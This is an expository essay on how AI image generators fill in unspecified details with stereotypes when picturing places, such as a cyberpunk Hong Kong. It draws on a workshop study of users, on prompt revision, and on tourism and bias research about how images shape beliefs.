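# Stereotypes in AI-generated images of places the user has never visited

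## How a place name becomes a picture

A text-to-image model is a computer program that produces an image from a prompt, a written description that can be as short as a single phrase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people make more than 3 billion images a week with the company's models. Some of those images show real cities and countries, and some of the people who request them have never been there. The results often rely on stereotypes, which are fixed and widely shared simplifications of a place or its people. A stereotype can enter at several points between the user's first idea and the finished image, and following a single request shows where.

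The phrase "a street in Hong Kong in the evening" specifies a city, a kind of place and a time of day. Anyone who knows the city can also infer that traffic keeps to the left, drivers sit on the right, and road signs are in both Chinese and English. Almost everything else is open. The street could run between the office towers of Central, through the markets of Sham Shui Po or past a village in the New Territories. The year could be 1965 or 2026. The residents could be rich or poor, the pavement packed or empty, and the shop signs neon, painted or missing. The weather could be wet or dry, and the sky could be at dusk or fully dark. The phrase also doesn't specify whether the image should look like a photograph.

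Each of these is an unspecified detail, which the image must show but the prompt does not determine. A system's default scene is the one it usually shows when a detail is unspecified.

### Why there is always a default

Linguists call a description underspecified when it leaves open something that a full interpretation would need. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) applied this idea to image generation in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*. They observe that any description of reasonable length omits most of what a viewer would see. Writers rarely mention where the light comes from or that the people in a scene are wearing clothes. Descriptions also leave out objects that an event implies, such as the tool a monkey would need to cut a cake.

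For images of places, the most important details a sentence leaves out are those that depend on location. One example in the paper is a sentence about a man counting money in a car. It names no country, but the banknotes, the number plate and the side the steering wheel is on all vary by country. Adding "in Hong Kong" would specify all three. It would specify much less about wealth, crowding or weather, which vary within the city.

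A prompt can leave out the weather, but a picture of a street has to show the pavement as wet or dry. Hutchinson and colleagues consider two ways to handle details that a prompt leaves open. Under "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the system keeps the image as vague as the prompt, for instance by blurring the background, turning figures away from the viewer or drawing them as stick figures. This can hide a face, but a blurred picture is of little use to someone who wants to see Hong Kong. Under "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system returns a set of images that differ in whatever the prompt left open. Hutchinson and colleagues consider this approach more practical, but acknowledge that it is hard to measure diversity (how much the images made for one prompt differ from each other) and to decide which possibilities belong in the set.

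Even a varied set of images involves choices, since four pictures cannot cover every district in every kind of weather. It therefore makes more sense to ask which default a system has, and how often it appears, than to object that it has one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six in ten online photographs of Hong Kong streets at night show neon signs. A system that put neon in six of every ten images would reproduce the mix in the photographs, while one that put neon in all ten would overrepresent it. Neither figure would measure how many of the city's streets have neon, because photographers choose what to photograph.

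Hutchinson and colleagues expected that models would use correlations in their training data to fill in details the prompt leaves out, and that this would produce stereotypes. Their position paper gives example images but no counts, so it explains why the problem should arise but doesn't measure its size.

### From the first impression to the finished image

A person who has never been to Hong Kong still has some impression of it from films, news or other people's photographs, and that impression affects what they type in the prompt. Someone who imagines neon and rain may include those words, and the system then shows neon and rain because the user asked for them. Others type only the place name and leave the other details to the software.

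In many commercial systems, the next stage is prompt revision, in which a language model automatically rewrites the user's prompt before the image is made. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* that users typically cannot switch this off. Developers can read the revised text through the API, the interface that lets one program call another, but web interfaces do not display it.

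OpenAI's *Image generation*, a documentation page for developers, includes an example of how a revised prompt can fill in details the user left open. The user requests a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, which leaves it unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt gives the scarf to the otter. It also describes both animals as cute and friendly and specifies a warm style, none of which the user mentioned.

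Prompts for images of cities are also revised before they reach the image model. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, sent OpenAI's language model GPT-4o the request "Generate an image of Vienna." In the session they reproduce, the revised prompt called for St. Stephen's Cathedral, the State Opera, baroque buildings and lively streets full of people and trams. The original request had not specified architecture, crowding or mood, but the image model received these details as if the user had asked for them. Urman and colleagues found that prompt revision is itself a cause of stereotyped images, separate from the image model's own tendencies.

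The system then converts the prompt, revised or not, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image. Similar items have similar lists. Training on captioned pictures links these numbers to visual features, so the numbers for "Hong Kong" reflect which pictures people put online with that name and how common each kind is.

Many image models produce a picture by removing noise from a field of random specks, like the screen of an untuned television. The model is trained to estimate which part of a noisy image is noise. At each step it makes that estimate using the embedding as a guide, removes some of the noise and repeats the process on what remains. Early steps tend to fix the broad layout, such as a strip of sky between tall buildings, and later ones add edges, lettering and reflections on the road. The model doesn't use a map at any step. A different field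 of specks leads to a different picture, so one prompt can give a new street each time, though how much the streets differ depends on the training images and on how strongly the prompt steers each step.

Autoregressive models, which Hutchinson and colleagues also list, instead build an image from small pieces, predicting each piece from the ones before it. They too have to fill in details the prompt leaves out, such as what is on the pavement.

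According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, ChatGPT also uses a language model to screen requests against company policy before generating an image, and a monitoring model to examine the finished image before the user sees it. The published tests cover sexual content, hate, violence, extremism and similar categories, and a clichéd picture of a street doesn't break the rules in any of them.

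Finally, the user accepts the image, edits it or tries again. OpenAI advertises Images 2.5 as better at changing only what the user asks to change. This helps users who can spot what is wrong, but when users don't know the place, any defaults they fail to notice stay in the image. They have little to compare the image with except the impression they started from, so an image that matches that impression will probably look right to them.

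### Which systems revise the prompt or search the web

Two of the main services in late 2026 are ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released to all ChatGPT users in September, and Google's Nano Banana models. Google's *Nano Banana image generation* lists Nano Banana 2.1 as the main general-purpose model. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that Google Pics, an app for making and editing images, began moving to that version on November 16.

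Whether a prompt is revised depends on how it reaches the image model. A second OpenAI page, also titled *Image generation*, describes two routes for developers. They can send a prompt straight to an image model, or they can converse with a language model that calls the image model as a tool. OpenAI states that the language model automatically revises the prompt on the conversational route. Some image models have revised prompts even when called directly. Liu and colleagues give the example of DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI model.

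The evidence on Google is less complete. Urman and colleagues collected revised prompts from Imagen 4, another Google image model, but did not test Nano Banana. They also used two open-source models, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2 dev, which have no built-in revision and so receive the user's prompt unchanged.

Searching the web before drawing is usually optional. When Google introduced Nano Banana 2 in February, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted a product manager who said that it uses information and images from web search to render specific subjects more accurately. Google's *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* makes the same claim to developers. But Google's documentation describes search as a tool that developers add to a request, and the basic example doesn't use it. The Decoder's *Google explains the differences between its three Nano Banana image generation models*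 describes a demonstration of image search using a church in Voiron, France. At that point, image search worked only through the API, not in the consumer Gemini app.

OpenAI limited web search to paying users. Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026) reported in April that Images 2.0 had a standard mode for everyone and a "thinking" mode for paying users, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* adds that the model can search the web while it reasons. OpenAI's announcement of Images 2.5 does not mention web search, so it is unclear whether the newer version works the same way. If someone enters the Hong Kong phrase in a free account, ChatGPT will probably revise the prompt but not search the web.

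These arrangements change quickly, and research lags behind. The Vienna study is based partly on GPT Image 1, which OpenAI shut down on October 23, 2026.

### Four faults that are easy to confuse

People who complain about a generated picture of a place may mean that it is inaccurate, narrow, stereotyped or demeaning. A picture can have just one of these faults or all four, and each requires different evidence.

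An inaccurate picture shows something untrue of the place. Liu and colleagues reproduce an image with St. Stephen's Cathedral in the foreground and the Vienna State Opera behind it. Both buildings are real, but nobody standing at that spot could see them together. A resident might notice the error at once, but a stranger has no reason to. Researchers measure geographic fidelity, which is relevant to this kind of error, by comparing generated images with real photographs of the requested place.

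Narrowness is visible only across a set of images. Liu and colleagues ran the Vienna request in 30 separate sessions for each model and found that the models kept depicting the same landmark or similar ones. Even if every image had shown the cathedral perfectly, together they would have presented a city of about two million people as one church. Web search may not help, since reference photographs can correct a building's shape and still leave the same building in every picture. Returning one image at a time, the default in OpenAI's API, also hides the problem, because a user who asks once can't see what repeated requests would have produced.

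Researchers sent the prompts themselves in both the Vienna sessions and the study of revision. These studies measure what the software contributes when someone names a place, not how people picture places they have never visited.

A set of images can be narrow without being stereotyped. Urman and colleagues call a narrow representation of a culture "flattening"; applied to places, it means showing a varied place through a few repeated features. They treat stereotyping as flattening in which those features are familiar and simplified. If a system put the same quiet post office in every picture of Hong Kong, it would flatten the city without repeating a stereotype. If it always showed the neon-lit, rain-soaked city of cyberpunk fiction, it would also stereotype it. The distinction is not sharp. A cathedral on the cover of every guidebook may already count as a stereotype of Vienna, which is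 a concern for Liu and colleagues. Software can count how often a feature recurs, but someone still has to judge whether it is a cliché. Urman and colleagues did this by reading through the most distinctive words for each country.

A demeaning picture presents a place or its people as inferior, dirty or dangerous. If a user asks for "an ordinary home in Nairobi" and receives a shack beside an open drain, the picture may be accurate, since such homes exist, but presenting it as the ordinary case is insulting. Hutchinson and colleagues similarly note that a portrait of a black woman and the words "an angry person" are each harmless, but returning the portrait in answer to those words repeats an old slur. Finding this fault therefore requires looking at the prompt and the image together. Even that check would miss the many stereotypes that aren't demeaning. Images of Paris that show only café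 terraces, for example, flatter the city but leave out most of the places where Parisians live.

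## A workshop on picturing unvisited places in Hong Kong

In *I Recall the Past*, He, Su and colleagues (2025) watched participants write prompts, including some who were picturing places they had never seen, whereas researchers wrote the prompts in the Vienna sessions and the study of prompt revision. They recruited twenty participants across China, mostly between 18 and 35, and had each make images of two heritage sites with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone can download and modify.

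One of the two sites was a place the participant knew and remembered. The other came from a list of ten sites in Hong Kong, and nineteen of the twenty participants had never been to theirs. The workshop was mainly about the familiar places, because the researchers wanted to know how people use an image generator to tell personal stories about heritage. The Hong Kong task was a comparison, to show what changes when the user has no such story.

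Before writing a prompt for the Hong Kong task, participants saw about three photographs of the site and read a short introduction to it, which is more preparation than most people do before they type a place name into ChatGPT. After seeing the result, they could revise the prompt as often as they liked. Here too, a language model processed the prompts before they reached the image model, but ChatGPT was used to translate them for Stable Diffusion, not to embellish them.

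### Fewer corrections for the unfamiliar site

He and colleagues laid out each participant's images in order and marked those in which the participant had substantially changed the colour, structure or objects shown. Four participants (P3, P7, P9 and P15) made such changes to images of the familiar site, but only P20 did so for the Hong Kong site. P7, P13 and P18 also produced more than twice as many images of the familiar site as of the unfamiliar one, and the paper reports nobody who did the reverse.

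According to He and colleagues, people who remember a place keep adjusting the picture until it matches their memory. Without a memory to match, participants wrote general descriptions and accepted the details the AI supplied. P1, who had to picture a fruit market, disliked the composition of one image but still thought it "objectively" expressed what it was meant to. P1 did not seem to consider personal dislike a good enough reason to call the picture wrong.

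The counts are too small to establish this by themselves. Five people made substantial changes in only one of the two tasks, and four of them did so for the familiar site. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance three times in eight. All three people who made far more images of one site favoured the familiar one, but three people would all favour the same site by chance one time in four. P7 belongs to both groups, so the whole pattern comes from six participants who worked harder on the familiar site and one who worked harder on the unfamiliar one.

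People might also stop early for other reasons. Participants had childhood memories and hometown pride tied to the familiar sites, while the researchers assigned the Hong Kong sites, and people generally take less trouble over a place that means nothing to them. The order of the tasks may also matter, since He and colleagues describe the Hong Kong pictures as additional images, which suggests that participants made them second, when they were more practised with the software and perhaps more tired. A fairer comparison would give half the participants the unfamiliar site first and include an unfamiliar site that they had some reason to care about.

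Participants' comments on particular pictures are better evidence than the counts because they show which details participants noticed and what they compared them with.

### Errors that participants caught at places they knew

P7 wanted to show a temple street during a festival named after Tangqiu, a traditional Chinese food made of sugar balls. P7 found the generated buildings flashy and colourful, more like a Chinatown than the serene surroundings of a temple. The picture showed a stereotype of Chinese streets that is common abroad instead of the particular street P7 wanted, and P7 recognised the stereotype immediately.

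The image generator got other details of the same street wrong too. P7 used inpainting, a function that redraws a selected part of an image, to add "a little girl". The girl looked Western, and still had Western features after P7 changed the request to "Chinese little girl". P7 also tried "sugar ball", "gobstopper" and "jawbreaker" to get the sugar balls, but none of them produced anything like Tangqiu.

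He and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of relevant training data, and name five participants who felt that important cultural elements were missing from their images. Language probably contributed to the failure with Tangqiu. Gobstoppers and jawbreakers are large hard sweets, so a model that drew them correctly would still have drawn the wrong food. The researchers suggest that participants might have had different results if they had been able to write in their own language, with a model trained on multilingual data.

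P15 had a different complaint, about a clock tower in their hometown. The generated buildings looked mostly European, but P15 remembered modern buildings with some local character, in a town that had changed a great deal over about thirty years. P15 acknowledged that these buildings had no ancient history. Such a town is harder to prompt for than a temple, because "Chinese architecture" would more likely have produced curved roofs than a provincial town of the 1990s. Only someone who knew the town could tell that both the European buildings and the curved roofs were wrong.

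These cases are good evidence of what the software added, because P7 had not asked for a Chinatown or a Western child, and P15 had not asked for Europe. P7's attempts with the girl and the sweets also show that noticing a fault is not enough to correct it.

Participants did not always mind such faults. Some found that an odd result gave them a new view of a place they knew well, and P13 began to think about how deities look in different cultures. He et al. hypothesise that seeing a foreign version of their own heritage might make people more aware of their biases about other cultures. This depends on the user recognising the version as foreign, which P7 and P15 could do at home but most participants could not do in Hong Kong.

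### P5 and the cyberpunk street

P5's unfamiliar site was Central Mid-levels, a steep district above Hong Kong's business centre. P5 had visited the city a few times but never this district. The prompt printed in the paper includes "cyber punk", a science fiction genre that has borrowed from Hong Kong's streets for decades. It also includes "no humans", but P5 found the picture fittingly crowded and said it matched their memory of the city as stifling and humid.

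P5 put the word "cyberpunk" in the prompt because so many science fiction films and shows are set in Hong Kong and Tokyo, and then recognised the cliché in the result. We therefore can't tell from the picture whether Stable Diffusion would have shown a cyberpunk street by default. The paper also names P6 and P12 as participants who brought a generalised impression of the place into their images, which makes three people out of twenty.

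P5 had visited Hong Kong as well as seen it in films. The humidity and crowding came from the visits and the films supplied a style for them, but P5 treated the combination as a single impression of the city. Evidently, people who have been to a city can still fall back on its clichés when they picture a district they haven't seen.

The crowding is harder to explain, because the prompt excluded people. One explanation may be the prompt format used for this kind of model. P5 wrote a string of short tags separated by commas, a format that comes from Danbooru, a website where users label anime drawings in great detail and "no humans" is a routine label for scenery. *TIPO* (2024), which describes a method for automatically lengthening short prompts, gives an example that begins with "scenery, no humans". The method adds storefronts, power lines, road signs, parked vehicles, a utility pole and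 Chinese text, which fill the street without adding people. P5 may have meant that the buildings were crowded together.

The tag "no humans" may also have come from a program that labels images automatically, rather than from P5. Such programs are common among people who adapt Stable Diffusion. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, examined these labels in the training records of models on CivitAI, a site where users share image models. If P5 or a workshop assistant ran a photograph through such a program, the tag would describe the photograph rather than P5's idea of Hong Kong. He et al. do not say how the list was made.

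The crowding may also have come from the reference image. P5's picture used ControlNet, an addition to Stable Diffusion that makes the output follow the layout of another image. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) describes the method. The software reduces the reference to a simple guide, such as its outlines or a depth map, which records how far away each part of the scene is. ControlNet leaves the original image model unchanged and attaches a trained copy of part of it, which takes the guide as input and adjusts the image at each step of noise removal.

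The text prompt can contribute very little when ControlNet is used. During training, Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the prompts with empty text so that the network would learn to recognise content from the guide alone. The trained system could turn a sketch into a sensible picture without a prompt. If P5's reference showed a narrow street between towers, ControlNet could have reproduced that density even if the prompt didn't mention it. But outlines and depth maps contain no colour, so a neon glow would have had to come from the prompt or from the image model's own tendencies.

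The workshop used Anything V5, an anime model based on Stable Diffusion. *AnimateZero* (2023), a paper on turning still images into video, lists it under anime. According to the maker's notes, reproduced on *Core ML Converted Model*, a page on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, the first version in the series was built by merging all the anime-style models available at the time. Another Hugging Face page, *Anything V3*, describes an earlier version as intended for anime and able to read Danbooru tags.

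The maker warns in its notes that version 5 needs precise prompts, but participants wrote general descriptions for places they didn't know. Large eyes, pale hair and vaguely European streets are also common in anime, so some of what P7 and P15 saw as Western could be anime style rather than a view of China that other image models share.

The amount of distortion from such tuning varies widely. In *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) asked 103 models for three pictures of each of a hundred ordinary objects. Their bias score rises when a model adds things the prompt did not mention, leaves out things it did mention, or keeps adding the same few extras. Anime models averaged −1.15, which indicates more bias than the general-purpose models' average of −1.60. A separate program failed to recognise the requested object in about 8% of the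 anime models' pictures and 0.2% of the general-purpose models'.

The anime models varied widely, though, and a January 2023 model with Anything in its name scored −1.58, almost the same as the general-purpose average. Vice and colleagues tested objects rather than cities. Their results are a reason to distrust the workshop's images as a guide to ordinary image generators, but they don't show how far Anything V5 would distort a street in Hong Kong.

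Rerunning P5's request with variations would have answered much of this. Keeping the same reference image and starting noise but removing "cyber punk" would show how much the word contributed. Removing the reference image would show whether the density came from it, and using a model made for photographs would show the effect of the anime tuning. Each version would need many images, because a single pair can differ by chance. The workshop included no such tests. He and colleagues designed it to study how people create images, so it made sense to let participants combine words and reference images freely.

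### P1 and the fruit market

P1's site was a wholesale fruit market, which P1 wanted to show among skyscrapers. The idea came from the photographs, and apparently not from any film or genre. Unlike P5, P1 did not add a style to the prompt, and the mistakes in this case were less obvious.

According to He and colleagues, the market's most typical architectural feature is its rooftop, which carries stone signs with old-style, three-dimensional calligraphy. The generated buildings had no such signs and looked commonplace. P7 could name what was wrong with the temple street, but P1 did not notice the problem with the market. P1 was looking for something that matched the general idea of an old market in a big city, and the picture did.

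To P1, the picture suggested an urban village, which in China is a former rural settlement, often with cheap housing, that a growing city has surrounded. P1 imagined that the young people had left to find work and that a few elderly residents remained to sell fruit from stalls. The real market is a hub for fruit imported from around the world, with many traders and a lot of transport. The picture made a busy commercial site look poor and left behind, or at least did nothing to prevent that impression.

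It is uncertain how much of the misreading came from the generated image. P1 had also seen photographs of an old market, and an old building can suggest decline. Participants received a short introduction, and P1 may not have remembered it. To isolate the effect of the image, the researchers would have had to ask P1 about the market after the photographs and again after the image.

However, P1 said that making the picture had "refreshed" their impression of the market. P1 expected that impression to become a mixture of the generated images and the ones seen before, despite knowing which were generated. P1 also said that the reality might be different. This is one person's account, given soon after the task, and He and colleagues did not check later what P1 remembered.

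P5 and P1 made different mistakes, so the same remedy might not help both. A warning about clichés might have made P5 reconsider the word "cyberpunk", but it would have done little for P1, who had used no obvious cliché and needed to know about the signs on the roof.

Both cases also concern a city that is better known from film and television than most. All ten unfamiliar sites were in Hong Kong, and He and colleagues acknowledge that earlier impressions of the region may have influenced what participants made. Someone in China picturing a market in Paraguay might have far fewer impressions to draw on when writing the prompt and leave more to the model. Larger studies that compare residents with outsiders can provide better evidence of who notices errors, but the workshop is valuable because it recorded what people said while looking at the picture.

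### What He and colleagues recommend

In general, He and colleagues advise that an image generator should offer suggestions and not control the story. For users who don't know a place, they recommend real photographs and official descriptions as a check on both the software's errors and the user's misconceptions. This is sensible, but the participants had already received a modest version of it, and P1 still missed the signs after seeing photographs and reading an introduction. References may work better if they stay beside the generated image while the user judges it, or if a caption lists the features to look for. The workshop did not compare these arrangements.

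He and colleagues also want users to get an explanation of each generation mistake, so that they don't waste time on something the model can't draw. This would have helped P7, who kept searching for a word that would produce Tangqiu. It is less useful for P1, since someone or something has to detect a mistake before it can be explained.

Their technical suggestions include better-written prompts and further training on human feedback, in which people rate images and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. The choice of raters would matter, because people who share P5's impression of Hong Kong might well prefer the cyberpunk street, and training on their ratings would then strengthen the stereotype.

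The remaining proposals involve people who know the sites. Communities and official sources could describe a place's distinctive features, and developers could build training data from those descriptions. Individual stories would broaden the data beyond popular or influential accounts. Heritage staff could also correct finished images. Any of these people could presumably have told P1 about the calligraphy on the roof, but someone generating a picture of the market at home would have to know there was something to ask about.

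## How films, news and generated images shape ideas of distant places

Impressions like P5's idea of Hong Kong influence where people travel, so tourism researchers have studied them since the 1970s. The researchers call such an impression a destination image, meaning everything a person believes, feels and expects about a place. *Place Brand Satisfaction Elements*, a book chapter on place marketing, cites a 1965 account in which people build this image from a few impressions chosen from a flood of information.

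### Where the impressions come from

*The Meaning and Measurement of Destination Image* (Echtner and Ritchie, 1991) describes an early model by the tourism scholar Gunn. In this model, people first form an "organic" image of a place from what they happen to learn through films, books, news reports, school lessons and the opinions of family and friends. When they consider a trip, brochures, guidebooks and travel agents may alter that image, producing an "induced" image. First-hand experience changes the image again in the last of the model's seven phases.

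*Motion Picture Impacts on Destination Images* (Kim and Richardson, 2003) summarises a more detailed scheme, published by Gartner in 1993, which has eight kinds of source. Four involve promotion: ordinary advertising, information from tour operators, endorsements within advertisements, and endorsements in newspaper articles that seem independent. News and popular culture make up a fifth kind, which Gartner calls autonomous. Solicited and unsolicited opinions from friends and relatives are two more, and the eighth is an actual visit.

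According to Kim and Richardson, news and films may be especially powerful in shaping ideas of a place because they show a lot of it in a short time, reach people who would never open a brochure, and seem less biased than advertising. If a person has no plans to visit a place, news and films may be almost their only sources of information about it.

A film can shape people's idea of a place even if it was shot somewhere else. Much of *Braveheart*, a film about medieval Scotland, was shot in Ireland, but tourists told researchers that they had come to Scotland to see the places in the film.

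People who visit a place tend to come back with more complex knowledge of it, though P5's case shows that this may not include the districts they didn't visit.

### What a film changed in viewers' minds

Kim and Richardson used *Before Sunrise* (1995) to test the effect of a film. In it, a young American man and a young French woman meet on a train, get off in Vienna and fall in love while exploring the city. The researchers randomly assigned 109 students from a film course at an American university to watch either *Before Sunrise* or *Groundhog Day*, a comedy unrelated to Vienna. The students answered questions about Vienna immediately afterwards. The researchers excluded incomplete responses and five people who had been to the city, leaving 53 students who had watched *Before Sunrise* and 39 who had watched *Groundhog Day*.

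Those who had seen *Before Sunrise* rated Vienna as more relaxing, with an average score of 1.74 against 1.06 in the other group. They were also more interested in visiting. The two groups did not differ significantly in how exciting, pleasant or stimulating they thought the city was.

The results for more factual beliefs are less convincing. Kim and Richardson report that the film improved students' opinion of Vienna's attractions and of its transport, safety and people, but worsened their opinion of basic comforts. Yet its viewers gave higher average ratings to two of the three comforts, accommodation and hygiene, and rated only food lower. The groups may also have become less comparable after random assignment, because the exclusions removed 15 of the 54 students in the *Groundhog Day* group and only two of the 55 in the other.

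*Before Sunrise* did not make students feel that they knew Vienna. Both groups rated their familiarity below 2 on a seven-point scale. A film can therefore change how people feel about a city even if they rightly consider it unfamiliar. Someone who tells an image generator's developers that they know nothing about Vienna may still have a fairly definite picture of it.

*The Influence of a Film on Destination Image* surveyed viewers in the United States, Canada and Spain before and after they watched *The Motorcycle Diaries*, and found that the film changed their perceptions of South America. A survey before the film provides a baseline, but it can prompt people to pay more attention to the scenery, which is why Kim and Richardson asked their questions only once. Both studies measured immediate effects, so neither shows whether the new impressions lasted.

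### How Hong Kong and Tokyo became the cyberpunk city

Cyberpunk stories combine advanced technology with urban decay. Much of the genre's look comes from *Blade Runner* (1982), which is set in a rainy, neon-lit Los Angeles in 2019. In *How 'Blade Runner' Cyberpunk-ed Hong Kong*, an article for the Hong Kong museum M+, Davies (2019) notes that the director Ridley Scott and the designer Syd Mead named Hong Kong as an inspiration, along with New York, Tokyo and Singapore. Davies thinks the film most resembled Hong Kong because of the city's tall buildings and cluttered neon. But the film's streets also have a sushi bar and a giant screen showing a geisha, so they combine several Asian cities.

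Novels did more to establish Tokyo's place in the genre. In *On the Edge of Spaces*, Wong (2000) traces the Night City of William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) to the Tokyo Bay area. But the cover painting for a 1986 edition used Chinese characters, which Wong presumes came from Hong Kong shop signs. Gibson later set *Idoru* (1996) in a future Tokyo, and wrote in its acknowledgements that Kowloon Walled City, an extremely crowded enclave in Hong Kong, had haunted him since a Japanese director told him about it.

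Mamoru Oshii, the director of the Japanese animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), wanted to base its future city on real streets, and the film's artists made detailed sketches in Hong Kong. The designer Takeuchi Atsushi said that the film had no definite setting but that Hong Kong was obviously the model. Takeuchi felt that the city's billboards and neon conveyed a flood of information and that its skyscrapers seemed to be invading the older streets beside them.

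Ng (2021), in *Heart of Cyberpunk*, writes that the 2017 American remake of *Ghost in the Shell* returned to Hong Kong to film in Yau Ma Tei and along Victoria Harbour. Ng also quotes a fan who says that *Blade Runner* is set in Hong Kong. This is only one person's mistake, but it shows how a film can become part of someone's image of a city where it isn't set. Kwok and Coppoolse (2018), in *Hues on a Shell*, write that cyberpunk settings have been inspired by Chinatowns as well as cities in Asia.

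Critics call this way of depicting Asia techno-orientalism, a term associated with the media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins, who wrote about it in 1995. Orientalism, in the critical sense, means Western depictions of Asia as exotic and backward. Techno-orientalism depicts Asia as exotic and technologically advanced, and treats that advancement as a threat. In an online analysis, Chloe Li describes a mixture of fear and admiration that places the East in the past and the future but not the present.

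Davies makes a similar case against *Blade Runner*, whose pavements are full of people in conical straw hats selling noodles. Davies considers this a Hollywood stereotype of the 1980s and cites the film scholar Gina Marchetti, who traces the fear of an Asian-dominated future to the "yellow peril" and, before that, to medieval Europe's fear of Mongol invasion.

This criticism applies less easily to *Ghost in the Shell*. Its makers were Japanese, and Oshii chose Hong Kong because he expected it to become a model for other Asian cities. A Japanese director can exoticise Hong Kong too, but Western anxiety alone doesn't explain the cliché. Wong, who grew up in the city, warns that Hollywood has often misrepresented it, but still finds *Blade Runner* a useful way to think about how it is changing.

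### What the cyberpunk picture gets right and leaves out

Wong compares the film with the streets around Times Square, a shopping complex in one of Hong Kong's most densely populated areas. The streets look much like the film, with crowds, neon signs, rubbish and a huge video screen, and the complex towers over much older buildings and the remains of a street market. Someone who imagines Hong Kong as dense, bright and vertical, with old and new side by side, is right about this part of the city.

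The comparison fails when it comes to decay. Wong points out that Hong Kong is not in ruins and that the run-down flats visible from the mall's escalator are full of people, while the main characters' apartment buildings in *Blade Runner* are nearly empty. The screen at Times Square also showed local and international news as well as advertisements, and for several months a television channel held a live talk show in the square below. A generated picture could show the screen and the crowd accurately but give no hint that people gathered there to discuss politics.

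Some of the cliché is also out of date. Davies calls neon a "quaintly obsolescent" technology for representing the future. Bateman-Coe dates the end of Kowloon Walled City to 1994, but *Global Genres*, a 2026 post on Henry Jenkins's blog, describes its continuing influence on films, graphic novels and games. Even an accurate picture of a crowded street would leave out the villages, country parks and outlying islands that make up much of Hong Kong.

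Places sometimes change to match their popular image. Kim and Richardson cite an argument that television can cause this. Davies thinks new buildings in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing often look "more Hong Kong than Hong Kong itself". If so, a cyberpunk skyline may become a more accurate picture of some Chinese cities than it was when film-makers first borrowed it.

### Generated images as another source

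Generated images could belong in several of Gartner's categories. An image published by a tourist board is advertising, but people may mistake one posted without a label for a holiday photograph. Requesting an image is a little like asking a friend what a place looks like, although an image generator has no first-hand experience of the place.

Most experiments on generated pictures of destinations come from tourism research and test whether the pictures make people want to travel. In *AI-thenticity*, Bui, Filimonau and Sezerel (2024) propose a term for how authentic such pictures seem, arguing that this can determine whether tourists choose a destination.

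*Tropical Island Visual Strategies for Sustainable Tourism* (2025) compared photographs of Jiajing Island, off the Chinese province of Hainan, with generated versions. It analysed responses from 357 people who saw the photographs and 357 who saw the generated images. In both groups, people were more likely to want to travel if they found the images authentic, informative and calming, and if they thought well of the island's attractions and facilities. Emotional comfort was more strongly linked to wanting to travel among people who saw photographs (a coefficient of 0.30, compared with 0.11 for generated images), while beliefs about attractions and facilities were more strongly linked to it among those who saw generated images (0.27, compared with 0.14 for photographs).

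These figures describe which opinions went together within each group. They don't show which kind of image made more people want to go, because the study did not compare the groups' average intention to travel. It also did not measure people's beliefs before they saw the images, or report how many had already been to the island.

*Visual Divide in Tourism* (2026) studied sets of images rather than single images. It compared 20,000 generated images of London, Bali, Dubai, Sicily and Paris with 18,647 photographs from Flickr, and found that the generated images varied much less in technical qualities such as texture and noise. It then showed people sets of four images, either all generated or all photographs, and collected 136 usable responses. On a seven-point scale of visual sameness, the generated sets averaged 5.32 and the photographs 4.65. People who saw more sameness tended to find a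 set less creative and less authentic, though both links were weak, with coefficients of about −0.19. People who gave lower ratings for creativity and authenticity also tended to be less interested in travelling.

This suggests that viewers can notice when generated images are too alike, at least when they see several together, but not that they would notice a cliché. To isolate the effect of technical qualities, the researchers chose generated images and photographs with similar scenes. The Jiajing Island study also matched each generated image to a photograph in colour and composition. This matching was reasonable for the studies' purposes, but it removed most of the differences that a default scene would introduce. An experiment on stereotypes would have to let the image model determine the scene.

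### Do the pictures change beliefs?

The best evidence that biased pictures can change beliefs comes from research on occupations, so it applies to places only by analogy. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) asked 423 Americans to search Google. Some searched for images of 22 occupations each, others searched Google News for written descriptions of 22 occupations each, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. All participants then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

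People who had searched for images associated occupations with one gender more strongly than the other groups did, by an average of 0.06. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which averaged −0.32 among people who had read descriptions and −0.62 among those who had searched for images. Three days later, only the image group still showed more implicit bias than the control group on a test of how quickly people associate men with science and women with the liberal arts. Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit bias results suggestive, partly because researchers disagree about how reliable such tests are. The finding on the ratings is stronger, but those ratings were collected immediately after the searches.

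Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing these images in groups of three, each shown for 1.5 seconds. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

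The researchers had told participants that AI made the images, but this did not prevent the effect. However, some participants may have taken the images as a hint about what the researchers expected, and the experiment did not test whether the change lasted. In a separate task about moving dots, people underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them, while an accurate algorithm improved their judgements. By analogy, varied and accurate pictures of a city might correct a viewer's impression of it.

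The effect could be stronger for unfamiliar places than for occupations. Most adults have met people in many lines of work, but someone who has never been to Nairobi may have little to compare with a generated image of a street there. However, a person who asks for one picture out of curiosity may forget it within a day.

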